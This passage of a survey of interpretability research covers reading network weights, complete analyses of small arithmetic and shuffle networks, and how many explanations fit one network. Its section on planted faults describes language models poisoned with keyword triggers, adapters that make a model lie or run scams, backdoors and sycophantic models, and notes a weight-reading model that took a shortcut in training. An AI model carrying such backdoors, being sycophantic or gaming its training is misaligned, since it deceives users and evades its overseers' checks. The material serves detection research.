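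The paper calls this comparison a low bar, because it can show that training produced whatever the method found, but several incompatible explanations of a trained network may all pass. For probes and sparse autoencoders, the paper recommends limiting the kinds of explanation allowed. For ablations and other interventions, it recommends more targeted experiments, since a network may have several pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone.

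### Naming a game from its weights

In the other half of their study, Takehi and colleagues asked how much a reader could learn from the weights alone, without running the network as probes and ablations require. They trained four networks to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway (in which a chicken crosses a road), printed each network's 17,253 weights as text, and asked Astra which game the network played. The prompt, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, prohibited running code or using a calculator. Astra correctly identified all four games and gave 99% confidence for Breakout.

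In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) praised the team for releasing every log but pointed out that some of its experiments rest on three or four correct answers. The game result has held up, however. Goworek and colleagues found that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in 12 out of 12 attempts, but did no better than chance when the weights were shuffled. Smaller models are less reliable. Willison got three right answers out of three from Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on a laptop, but Goworek and colleagues got only 50 out of 132 from the same model.

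The task is easier than it sounds because each network's first layer is close to a map of where things happen in the game. The network receives the board as a 10×10 grid, with separate inputs, labelled in the prompt, for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. If no moving object ever appears on a square, training never adjusts the weights from that input, so they stay small. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, drew this map with three lines of code. It shows Breakout's paddle as a line along the bottom and the layout of Pac-Man's maze, and a person could recognise most of the games at a glance.

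Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three more games to find out whether Astra reads anything beyond the map. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action "do nothing". Astra found the nine holes and named the game every time, but incorrectly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. When shown a network that had learned to use only six of the holes, it found exactly those six. In another game, the player is an asteroid that dodges bullets as it falls towards a spaceship. Astra correctly described something that descends past moving hazards to a moving target, but it never identified the spaceship as the source of the hazards, and it called the game Frogger.

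The third game gave the best evidence of deeper reading. The player stays on the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire shots. In one run out of three, Astra noticed that these two actions had strong, specialised weights although the player never moved up or down, and inferred with 64% confidence that they were for shooting. In the other two runs, it mistook the targets for things to catch.

### Structure from the weights, names from memory

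In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of networks that played Atari games by reading the console's memory, 128 numbers with no spatial arrangement. Claude was right in 14 of 20 attempts: all ten for Pong and Freeway, four of five for Breakout, and none for Ms. Pac-Man. For Pong and Breakout, it first identified the memory locations with the largest weights, then recalled from published lists what those locations store. It identified the important locations for Ms. Pac-Man just as well, but couldn't recall a list that fitted them.

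When Claude has little to go on, it tends to guess something familiar. Kundu trained networks on four simple control problems and added dummy inputs and outputs to give them all the same shape. That shape happened to match that of a standard problem called LunarLander, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. But it recognised all ten of his untrained networks as untrained, so it did better on this negative control than the probes and sparse autoencoders did.

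Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, distinguished what Claude could read in a network's weights from what it remembered about the dataset. CIFAR-10 is a well-known set of small pictures in ten classes, which always come in the same order, with the four kinds of vehicle at positions 0, 1, 8 and 9. Given a network trained on it, Claude noticed that the weights divide the outputs into those four and the other six, and named the dataset. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to positions 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the group in its new place but still named the classes in the usual order, so it labelled cars and trucks as deer and horses. Its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong. It also mistook a network that classifies satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy for one that recognises animals, and labelled an output that favoured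 dark green as "frog" when the class was trees.

This is not clear evidence of underdetermination. The weights show that certain outputs belong together without naming them, but they also contain information that Claude didn't use. An output for trucks responds to different arrangements of pixels than an output for deer, so someone could probably tell them apart by tracing the calculation back to the pixels or generating pictures that activate each output. Claude had no tools in Ahmed's sessions, and it reported that it had looked closely at the first and last layers but only sampled the middle. Ahmed also ran most conditions only once.

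Kundu's language experiment comes closer to a case where evidence is really missing. He trained three small language models on English, Python code and Japanese in Roman letters, then removed the layers that connect the models' internal numbers to characters. Claude could do calculations on the remaining weights but could not run the network. He asked it to find the copying heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. Claude's answers included the right head in all 15 runs, but it said "English" all 15 times when asked which language the model had learned. In the original study, Astra had identified the language in six out of six attempts, so some evidence must remain without the characters. Claude estimated how many different characters each model used and found far more for Python, but didn't draw the right conclusion.

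### Finding a planted fault

A planted fault is a positive control with practical value, because developers would like to detect hidden behaviour before they run a model. Goworek and colleagues trained small language models to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared, then asked other models to pick out the poisoned one of a pair by reading the weights. They also tried adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. Guessing would be right half the time. The scores for Qwen3.8-27B on the poisoned models exclude runs that reached a length limit.

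| What the team planted | Astra | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Poison throughout training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 |
| Poison in extra training at the end | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 |
| An adapter that makes the model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 |
| An adapter with a hidden trigger | 30 of 64 | no better than chance |

Neither model ever found the keyword or described the harmful behaviour. Astra got its perfect score in the first row by noticing that some rarely used symbols had trained weights in only one of the two models it was comparing. It took these symbols for the trigger, but the weights were probably a side effect of training on gibberish that contained the symbols.

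Results differ most on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra two versions of a small language model, one of them trained to repeat whatever answer the user suggested, and Astra failed to identify the sycophant in all four attempts. Kundu trained three such pairs, and Claude identified the sycophant in both of its attempts on each pair. Kundu had also given Claude the model's vocabulary, which let it calculate how strongly each attention head copies answer labels such as "B". It isn't clear whether Astra had this information. Claude also named the same head in both attempts on each pair, so its six successes are closer to three independent ones. When Claude could also see where the models' attention went on sentences it chose, it named different heads. Kundu confirmed on 200 new prompts that these heads attend to the user's suggestion much more in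 the sycophant than in the other model.

A model can also be trained specifically to read weights. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) first taught a language model to predict the output of tiny transformers from their weights. On one part of the calculation, its accuracy stuck at 45%. They discovered that a method that ignored that part's weights would score 45.1%, so the model had found a shortcut and wasn't reading those weights. Accuracy on new networks rose to 99% once the model did only the multiplications and ordinary code did the rest. A second version, trained to spot harmless oddities, could also detect backdoors (hidden responses to a trigger) that it had never seen in training. Given one clean and one backdoored network, it rated the backdoored one as more suspicious 93% of the time for the standard type of backdoor, and 81% across four types, including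 some designed to escape detection. These networks have only about 2,000 weights.

Larger networks can also contain misleading weights. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that a language model represents more features than its activations can keep separate. As a result, a large weight can connect two features that are never active together in real text. Someone reading the weights would take it for part of the mechanism, although it does nothing useful or even does slight harm. To identify such weights, Turner and colleagues measure how much each one affects the model's output on real text, which requires running the network.

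## Small networks analysed completely, and a dispute over what one of them computes

Most attempts to interpret a trained network explain only part of what it does. But some networks are so small, and their tasks so simple, that researchers have tried to explain the whole calculation. These tasks have a finite number of possible inputs, so anyone can check an explanation against the network on all of them. Even so, two teams with full access to the same kind of network, trained on the same task, published incompatible accounts of how it works.

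### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, the count starts again after reaching a fixed number, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 is 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it memorised these and did badly on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the data its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. This delayed jump, which researchers call grokking, suggested that the network had found a general method.

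According to Nanda and colleagues, the method treats numbers as angles. The network first turns each number a into the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w is the angle of one step, a multiple of 360°/113. The middle layers then combine the two inputs by the trigonometric identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

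This adds the angles, and because a full turn brings a point back to where it started, the sum returns to 0 without an extra step. Finally, the network gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.

The sum 3 + 4 modulo 5 is 2. On a circle where each step is 72°, 3 + 4 is seven steps, or 504°, which is the same direction as 144°, the angle for 2. The table gives the score of each answer on this circle and on a second one with steps of 144°.

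| Answer c | Steps of 72° | Steps of 144° | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

The wrong answers that score high on one circle score low on the other, so the total separates the right answer more clearly. This matters more with 113 numbers, because the best wrong answer on any single circle scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five circles.

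Their formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Replacing the outputs with the formula's values cut the network's error (its loss) to about a fifth. Removing the five step sizes, or frequencies, from the network reduced it to guessing, while removing all the others improved it slightly. The remaining 5% of the variation therefore seems to be mostly noise.

Researchers can have all of a network's weights and still miss such a regularity if they look for the wrong kind. Networks also learn to multiply modulo a prime, but earlier researchers found every frequency present at once and concluded that the algorithm was different and harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to their choice of frequencies, which suited addition. When each nonzero number is written as a power of some fixed number, multiplying means adding the exponents. Modulo 7, for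 example, 2 is 3<sup>2</sup> and 6 is 3<sup>3</sup>, so 2 × 6 is 3<sup>5</sup>, which is 5. Described this way, the network has only a few frequencies and adds exponents on a circle.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether every network trained on modular addition learns the method above, which they call the clock. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and concluded that a standard transformer learns the clock, but that a version with its attention fixed in advance learns a different method, the pizza. The pizza only averages the two points, whereas the clock has to multiply coordinates.

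On a clock face, the pairs 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 6 and 7 add up to 1, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Every sum has its own line, so the lines cut the disc into slices, and the network only has to identify which slice a midpoint is in. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The pizza's score is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is 0 for opposite numbers. The network again gets around this by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. The pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle left in place, and 91.4% with three.

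The extra factor also helps tell the methods apart, because under the pizza method the score of the right answer should depend on the difference between a and b. Zhong and colleagues found this dependence in the network with fixed attention and much less in the standard one. When they isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its outputs and the clock formula explained 75%.

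Two later papers dispute that these are separate algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how a few remainders can identify a number. For instance, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In their account, each neuron in the first layer responds to numbers that are close together on one circle, which works like an approximate remainder, and a few circles together identify the answer. They found this pattern in networks with one to four layers. The clock and the pizza would then be two ways to carry out the same algorithm.

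In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the clock is possible but does not arise in practice. They downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one of each kind, and examined groups of neurons that share a frequency. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons form the pizza's disc almost perfectly.

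Anyone with the weights can check what those neurons receive, so that part of the disagreement is factual. But the two networks' outputs still differ in the way that Zhong and colleagues measured. Further measurement won't settle whether the networks use two algorithms or two versions of one, because that depends on how closely two computations must match to count as the same algorithm.

### Networks that learn to combine shuffles

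The possible shuffles of a row of cards form what mathematicians call a group. Doing one shuffle after another gives the same result as some single shuffle, one of the shuffles leaves the row unchanged, and every shuffle can be undone by a shuffle. In a longer sequence, it does not matter which neighbouring pair is combined first. Modular addition also forms a group, but with shuffles the order matters. If the cards are A B C, swapping the first two and then reversing the row gives C A B, while reversing the row and then swapping the first two gives B C A. The 120 shuffles of five cards make up the group S<sub>5</sub>, and the 720 shuffles of six cards make up S<sub>6</sub>.

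Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to name the single shuffle equivalent to two given shuffles done in sequence. They explained the result with representations, in the mathematical rather than the philosophical sense. A representation assigns each shuffle a matrix (a square grid of numbers) so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. The simplest useful one assigns the number 1 to a shuffle made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number. Two odd shuffles combine into an even one, just as −1 × −1 = 1. Another, the standard representation of S<sub>5</sub>, uses four-by-four matrices.

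Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs and multiplies them. To score a candidate answer c, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This total is highest when c is right, because the final matrix is then the identity matrix, which changes nothing. In modular addition the matrices are rotations and the total is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the method of Nanda and colleagues is a special case.

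In their main S<sub>5</sub> network, the formula explained 84.8% of the variation in the outputs using only the two representations described above. When they removed the part of the hidden layer's activity that matched the standard matrix of the combined shuffle, the network did worse than random guessing. Removing the parts that matched the two individual inputs made no difference.

### The coset account

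Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt this setup for S<sub>5</sub> and S<sub>6</sub> and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that the inputs to single neurons took only a few distinct values, and that the shuffles sharing each value formed a coset. The 24 shuffles in S<sub>5</sub> that leave the fifth card in place form a subgroup, because combining any two of them gives another. Adding the same extra shuffle to each member of a subgroup produces a coset, such as the 24 shuffles that move the fifth card to the front.

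A neuron can use cosets to check, for example, whether two shuffles together move the first card to the fifth place. The first shuffle moves that card to some position, and the second moves the card in some position to the fifth place. The first card ends up fifth exactly when these two positions are the same. The neuron gives the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and subtracts one shuffle's value from the other's, so the result is 0 when the positions match. ReLU also turns negative results into 0, so the neuron outputs 0 in 15 of the 25 combinations, although only 5 are matches. A second neuron with the signs reversed gives a positive output for the other 10. Checks of this kind for every card and every place are enough to identify the combined shuffle.

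Across 228 networks, the values of over 99% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall. Deleting the remaining neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S<sub>5</sub> networks. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the odd-and-even rule, where the matrices are single numbers. They also argued that most of the earlier evidence fits a coset explanation equally well. For example, if a network scores each answer by counting the cosets it shares with the correct answer, the scores will correlate with those Chughtai and colleagues predicted.

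They then intervened on the networks. If the coset account was right, reversing the sign of one input's contribution should ruin performance, reversing both should do no harm, and replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because a mismatch would then always produce a positive signal. All three predictions were right. However, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, that group has only trivial subgroups, so no network trained on it can be using cosets. The table gives average accuracy over 128 networks of each kind.

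| Intervention | Shuffles of five cards | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two inputs' weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The coset account had passed tests that networks without cosets also pass. Such interventions could have refuted it, but passing them was weak support.

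### An account that includes both

Wu and colleagues concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but missed how they work together. Their own account is easiest to picture with four cards, each represented by an arrow from the centre of a tetrahedron to a different corner. Every shuffle of the cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges the arrows in the same way. With five cards there are five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space, and the standard matrices rearrange them.

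Each neuron has a pair of arrows. One input shuffle moves the first arrow, the other input moves the second, and the neuron measures the difference between their final positions along one fixed direction. If the arrows end up in the same place, the difference is 0. This is a geometric version of the position check in the coset account. The matrices matter because they move the arrows, and cosets appear because the shuffles that send an arrow to a given place form a coset. Wu and colleagues proved that any neuron with both properties the earlier teams reported must have this form.

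The account also explains why the networks trained by Chughtai and colleagues learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size, which had surprised them. The other representation needs at least ten arrows. A complete circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair of arrows, so it takes at least 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard representation.

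### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

To test explanations more strictly, Wu and colleagues used compact proofs, a method they took from Gross and colleagues. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove how accurate it is without trying every input. For S<sub>5</sub>, trying everything means 14,400 pairs of shuffles. The alternative is a program that receives the weights together with the explanation and works as follows:

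1. It builds an idealised network that fits the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the idealised network's margin, the amount by which the right answer's score beats that of the best wrong answer.
3. For each input, it calculates an upper limit on how much the errors in the real network's scores could reduce that margin.
4. It counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than this limit. On those inputs the real network must be right, so their share is a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

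For example, if the margin is 10 and the errors can reduce it by at most 4, the answer is certain to be right. If they could reduce it by 12, the program doesn't count the answer as correct, even though it may well be. A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the idealised network would then be far from the real one and the limits on the errors would be too large.

Without shortcuts, the second and third steps would each take about as long as trying every input. The shortcut for the second step comes from the explanation. In the arrow account, a candidate's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer, so the margin is the same for every pair of shuffles and the program has to run the idealised network only once. For the third step, the program uses a general inequality to limit the errors in all the candidates' scores at once, instead of calculating each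 score separately.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S<sub>5</sub>, all close to perfectly accurate. The arrow account gave an average guarantee of 50.4%, but the guarantee was at least 95% for 45 networks and 0 for about half. Calculating it took 0.75 seconds on average, excluding the time taken to find the explanation, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. The coset account gave no useful guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues thought the account of Chughtai and colleagues left the crucial step, how ReLU neurons multiply matrices, unexplained, and they wrote no separate program for it.

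A guarantee of 0 does not refute an explanation, because the result also depends on choices made in translating the explanation into a program. Wu and colleagues admit that some of their choices may have made the guarantee for the coset explanation needlessly low. But when they inspected the networks where their own explanation scored 0, they found that many did depart from it, because the direction of measurement varied between neurons or some pairs of arrows had no neuron. Without these networks, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The departures were about as common in networks trained on S<sub>4</sub> and affected 78% of those trained on A<sub>5</sub>, the even shuffles of five cards.

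Even a guarantee near 100% does not show that an explanation is the only good one, because the program tests whether the idealised weights are close to the real ones, regardless of how those weights are described. Both readings of the XOR network could use the same idealised weights and so receive the same guarantee.

### What settled the dispute

Progress on the dispute came from a better hypothesis rather than more data. All three teams studied the same architecture on the same task, and all could read every weight and try every input. Wu and colleagues asked exactly which combinations of matrix entries each neuron uses, and guessed one of the key relations by analogy with modular addition. They also applied a stricter standard, which showed how much remained unexplained. Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues had each described their analysis as complete, whereas Wu and colleagues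 claimed to understand only about half of their networks, and found the gap when they tried and failed to prove guarantees.

The rival accounts seemed incompatible because each team had mistaken a true but partial description for the whole mechanism. Structure already present in the weights showed how the descriptions fit together, so this was not a case of underdetermination, at least for the networks that the arrow account fits. In 2025, however, McCracken and colleagues still wrote that the coset findings had refuted Chughtai and colleagues' account, without discussing Wu and colleagues' work.

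A mathematical result has since supported part of the new account. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that, for any finite group, training almost always drives each neuron towards a single representation, with weights of the simple, aligned form that Wu and colleagues had observed. The proof assumes that the network squares its inputs instead of using ReLU, and that it trains on the full table of answers in infinitely small steps. Its explanation of how the neurons jointly produce the right answer covers only groups in which order doesn't matter, such as modular addition. For shuffles, the proof describes only individual neurons, whereas the dispute was about how they combine.

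### From small networks to larger ones

Researchers have extended the analysis of modular addition to other kinds of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same periodic features and trigonometric identities in an image generator that receives two numbers as pictures and draws their sum. This network is more complex, but mathematicians still understand its task completely.

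Wu and colleagues describe compact proofs only for small networks: their own, those of Gross and colleagues, which pick the largest of four numbers, and those in a study of modular addition by Yip and colleagues. Such guarantees would be most valuable for large models, which have far too many inputs to try. But the method requires a definition of the right answer for every input, which exists for shuffles but not for most of what people ask a language model. It also requires an explanation precise enough to rebuild the network from. Wu and colleagues had such an explanation for about half of a set of networks with 128 hidden neurons each, and even for those they could not get a meaningful guarantee about the loss, which depends on how confident the answers are as well as whether they are right.

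## Counting the explanations that fit one network

In the dispute over shuffles, the rival accounts were parts of one mechanism. To find out whether that is typical, researchers would need a list of every explanation that fits a given network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) made such lists for networks small enough to search exhaustively. They asked whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that exactly one explanation meets a stated standard of evidence. Under the usual standards, hardly any of their networks had only one explanation.

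### Two strategies and their standards

Researchers can first find a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that seems to produce the behaviour, and then work out what its units stand for. Méloux and colleagues call a circuit perfect if it gives the same answers alone as the whole network does. To interpret the circuit, researchers assign each unit a logic gate and decide which of its activations count as 1 and which as 0. The interpretation must be consistent, meaning that each unit's value always matches what its gate would output for the values of the units that feed into it.

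Alternatively, researchers can start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for units that hold its intermediate results. They test each possible placement of these results with interchange interventions, which replace the units' activations with those from a different input. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues accepted only placements that scored 100%.

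Some variety among explanations is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that interpretations depend on the chosen level of detail, and that a circuit even counts as a trivial interpretation of itself. Méloux and colleagues avoid this variety by fixing the level. They call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms for the same behaviour, or if they put the same algorithm in different places. The second condition is broad, because a network might contain two copies of the same part. Their search is narrow, however, because it allows only simple readings of each unit. Other researchers have proved that without such limits, almost any network can match any algorithm.

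### An XOR network with 45,543 readings

Méloux and colleagues' main example computes XOR, like the hand-built network described earlier, but it has two hidden layers of three units each and learned its weights by training. They tried every circuit in it and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits averaged 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543. For the other strategy, they tested just two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect placements, with some for each algorithm.

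The paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit from a similar XOR network. The first two differ only in what the output unit does with the two units that feed into it, P and Q. In both interpretations, P is 1 when the network's two inputs are equal, and Q is 1 unless both inputs are 1. The output unit computes "not P" in one interpretation and "Q and not P" in the other.

| Situation | P | Q | "not P" | "Q and not P" |
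|---|---|---|---|---|
| input (0,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| inputs (0,1) and (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| input (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| only after a swap | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The interpretations differ only in the last row, which no input produces. A researcher could produce it by running the network on (1,1) and setting P to the value it has on (0,1). The consistency standard does not require this experiment, so both interpretations satisfy it.

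Other pairs in the list differ more. One unit in the first layer means "not both inputs are 1" if the boundary between 0 and 1 lies at −0.003, but "neither input is 1" if it lies at 0.321. Interventions also help to choose between these readings. When Méloux and colleagues tested 56 ways of writing XOR in the same network, only four formulas had perfect placements, with 12 such placements between them. Wherever the unit appears in these placements, it stands for "neither" or its opposite, never for "not both".

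The four formulas are also less varied than they look. They form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair differ only in swapping the labels 0 and 1 at some steps. One pair is the same as the other except for a redundant check. The remaining choice is mostly between similar units for the same step. The consistency standard had allowed 114,230 interpretations of this network. The two searches covered different sets of formulas, so interventions don't account for the whole drop, but much of the multiplicity seems to come from a weak standard.

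### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues then trained many networks with two to five units in each hidden layer. As the layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The true interpretation counts are higher because the team skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.

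Training on several tasks at once, by contrast, reduced the number of explanations. The number fell as the team went from training a network to compute one logic gate to training it to compute four, and adding a fifth and sixth made no clear difference. This is presumably because a network with more tasks has fewer units to spare. Language models do a great many tasks, which might reduce the number of explanations, but they also have far more components. Reducing a network's error further made only a modest difference, and the team found several explanations even for untrained networks that happened to compute a gate.

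The largest network they tried distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. It is too big to search completely, so they searched only its last few layers, which have three units each and a single output. These layers contain 3,209 perfect circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could feed into each of these circuits, so the whole network has either no perfect circuit or at least 3,209.

Méloux and colleagues found that selecting for simplicity did not narrow the many candidates to one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that a researcher should reject a completely different explanation just because it needs one more unit.

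### When control is enough

Another reply is that explanations don't need to be unique. If their purpose is to predict and control what a network does, and two of them do this equally well, a researcher can use either. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute about a kind of interchange intervention. To capture information spread over many units, researchers may swap a weighted combination of activations, called a direction, instead of the activation of a single unit. An automatic search finds the direction whose swaps best produce the predicted outputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that this search can pick a direction that the network doesn't normally use.

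They demonstrate the problem in a network that copies a number x to its output using three units:

h<sub>1</sub> = x, h<sub>2</sub> = 0, h<sub>3</sub> = x

y = 2h<sub>2</sub> + h<sub>3</sub>

Here h<sub>1</sub> has no effect on the output, h<sub>2</sub> is always 0, and h<sub>3</sub> carries the number. Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher replaces the sum h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub> with its value for input 5. The swap raises the sum from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each unit. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would if the researcher had swapped h<sub>3</sub> instead. This suggests that h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> together carry the number, although h<sub>1</sub> is disconnected from the output and h<sub>2</sub> is normally 0.

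Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the much-studied task of indirect object identification. Given "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that the model relies on a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and that one layer contributes little to it. The table shows what happened when Makelov and colleagues swapped activations between sentences with the names in opposite orders. In the second column, 0% means the swap had no effect, and a value above 100% means the model on average preferred the wrong name. The "running total" is the set of activations to which each layer adds its output.

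| What they swapped | Preference for the right name reduced by | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% | 0% |
| A direction found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction found in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping one direction inside the layer took the model nearly halfway to reversing its answer, even though swapping the whole layer didn't help. Removing the part of that direction that has no influence on later layers eliminated most of the effect. Makelov and colleagues call this result an illusion, but regard the direction in the running total of layer outputs as a real finding.

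Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think these directions reflect how networks spread information. They also consider a score of 4.2% a failure to find anything, since good explanations score far higher (about 85% in one of their studies).

Their other objection is that even h<sub>3</sub> in the toy network would fail the test in the table. They calculate that swapping only the connected part of its direction moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, but this is because they use a shortened vector. At full length, which is how Makelov and colleagues define a swap, the output reaches 5. It also reaches 5 for the misleading direction, because only one direction in this network affects the output, so the test can't distinguish the two. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction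 is artificial in the toy network, since describing the three units with different axes makes the two directions exchange roles. They reply that in a real model this redescription would have to mix separate components.

Méloux and colleagues argue that the dispute goes away once both sides state their goals, because a direction that reliably controls the output is useful whether or not the network normally uses it. That is enough for someone who only wants control, but it can mislead someone who wants to know what the network does by itself. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping such a direction is roughly equivalent to making a small edit to the weights. This could explain why other researchers were able to change a fact in a model's output by editing layers that don't seem to store it. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores the fact.

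### Interchangeable circuits or real rivals

If a network's rival circuits all do the same thing, a researcher who finds one has still learned something general about the mechanism. If they behave differently, reporting one as the mechanism could lead to false predictions. In 2026 several studies looked for rival circuits in language models, which are too large for researchers to list every such circuit.

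Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, make the best case that the differences are harmless. They tested five models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, on a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then other words, then A B C, and should produce D. They used five sets of words, four grouped by how common the words are and one mixed. An automatic method then removed every connection that barely affected the output, leaving a circuit. Three runs for each set of words in each model gave 75 circuits. Depending on the model, two circuits for the same set of words shared on average 39% to 80% of their combined connections, and two circuits for different sets shared 37% to 76%.

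The circuits for rare and common words contain different connections, but further tests suggest that the models handle both by the same mechanism. Connections that appeared in the circuits for only one set of words improved performance on the other sets 81% to 97% as much as on their own. The connections shared by most sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. Interchange interventions also indicated that the models' internal values were interchangeable between sets. As a positive control, small transformers were trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and the same tests detected the two mechanisms.

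These results are about word frequency, and other changes to the input may matter more. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits from different variants of one task can fail on each other's examples, which suggests that the model does switch mechanisms. To address this, the paper groups examples by how the model seems to process them, then searches for a separate circuit for each group.

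In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits that differ as much as possible. They again used the task with the two names in GPT-2, and penalised their search program for reusing connections from earlier circuits. Each circuit had to work with every connection outside it set to zero. Two of them, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, got every example right but shared only 96 connections. The circuits from 20 searches used 7,382 different connections in total, of which only 11 appeared in every circuit. They also prove that such dissimilar circuits must exist if the network behaves roughly linearly, because there are so many possible sets of connections that some very different ones will add up to nearly the same output.

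They conclude that the model has many distinct mechanisms for the task, but some of their results suggest that the circuits share a core. Removing the first circuit cut accuracy to 46%, about what guessing between the two names would give, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, it would probably have kept accuracy higher, although the other remaining connections may have interfered with it. The 11 connections common to all 20 circuits also got over 90% of examples right by themselves, and three of them were enough for 86.7%.

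Chen and colleagues argue that even these three connections aren't essential. Removing any one of them from the full model has little effect, but removing any two cuts accuracy to about 31%. When they excluded all three from the search, they found good circuits only after splitting the task by the order of the names. Within each order, the answer is always in the same position, so a circuit can succeed without detecting which name is repeated. Those circuits may therefore be solving an easier task.

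### Different analysts, different answers

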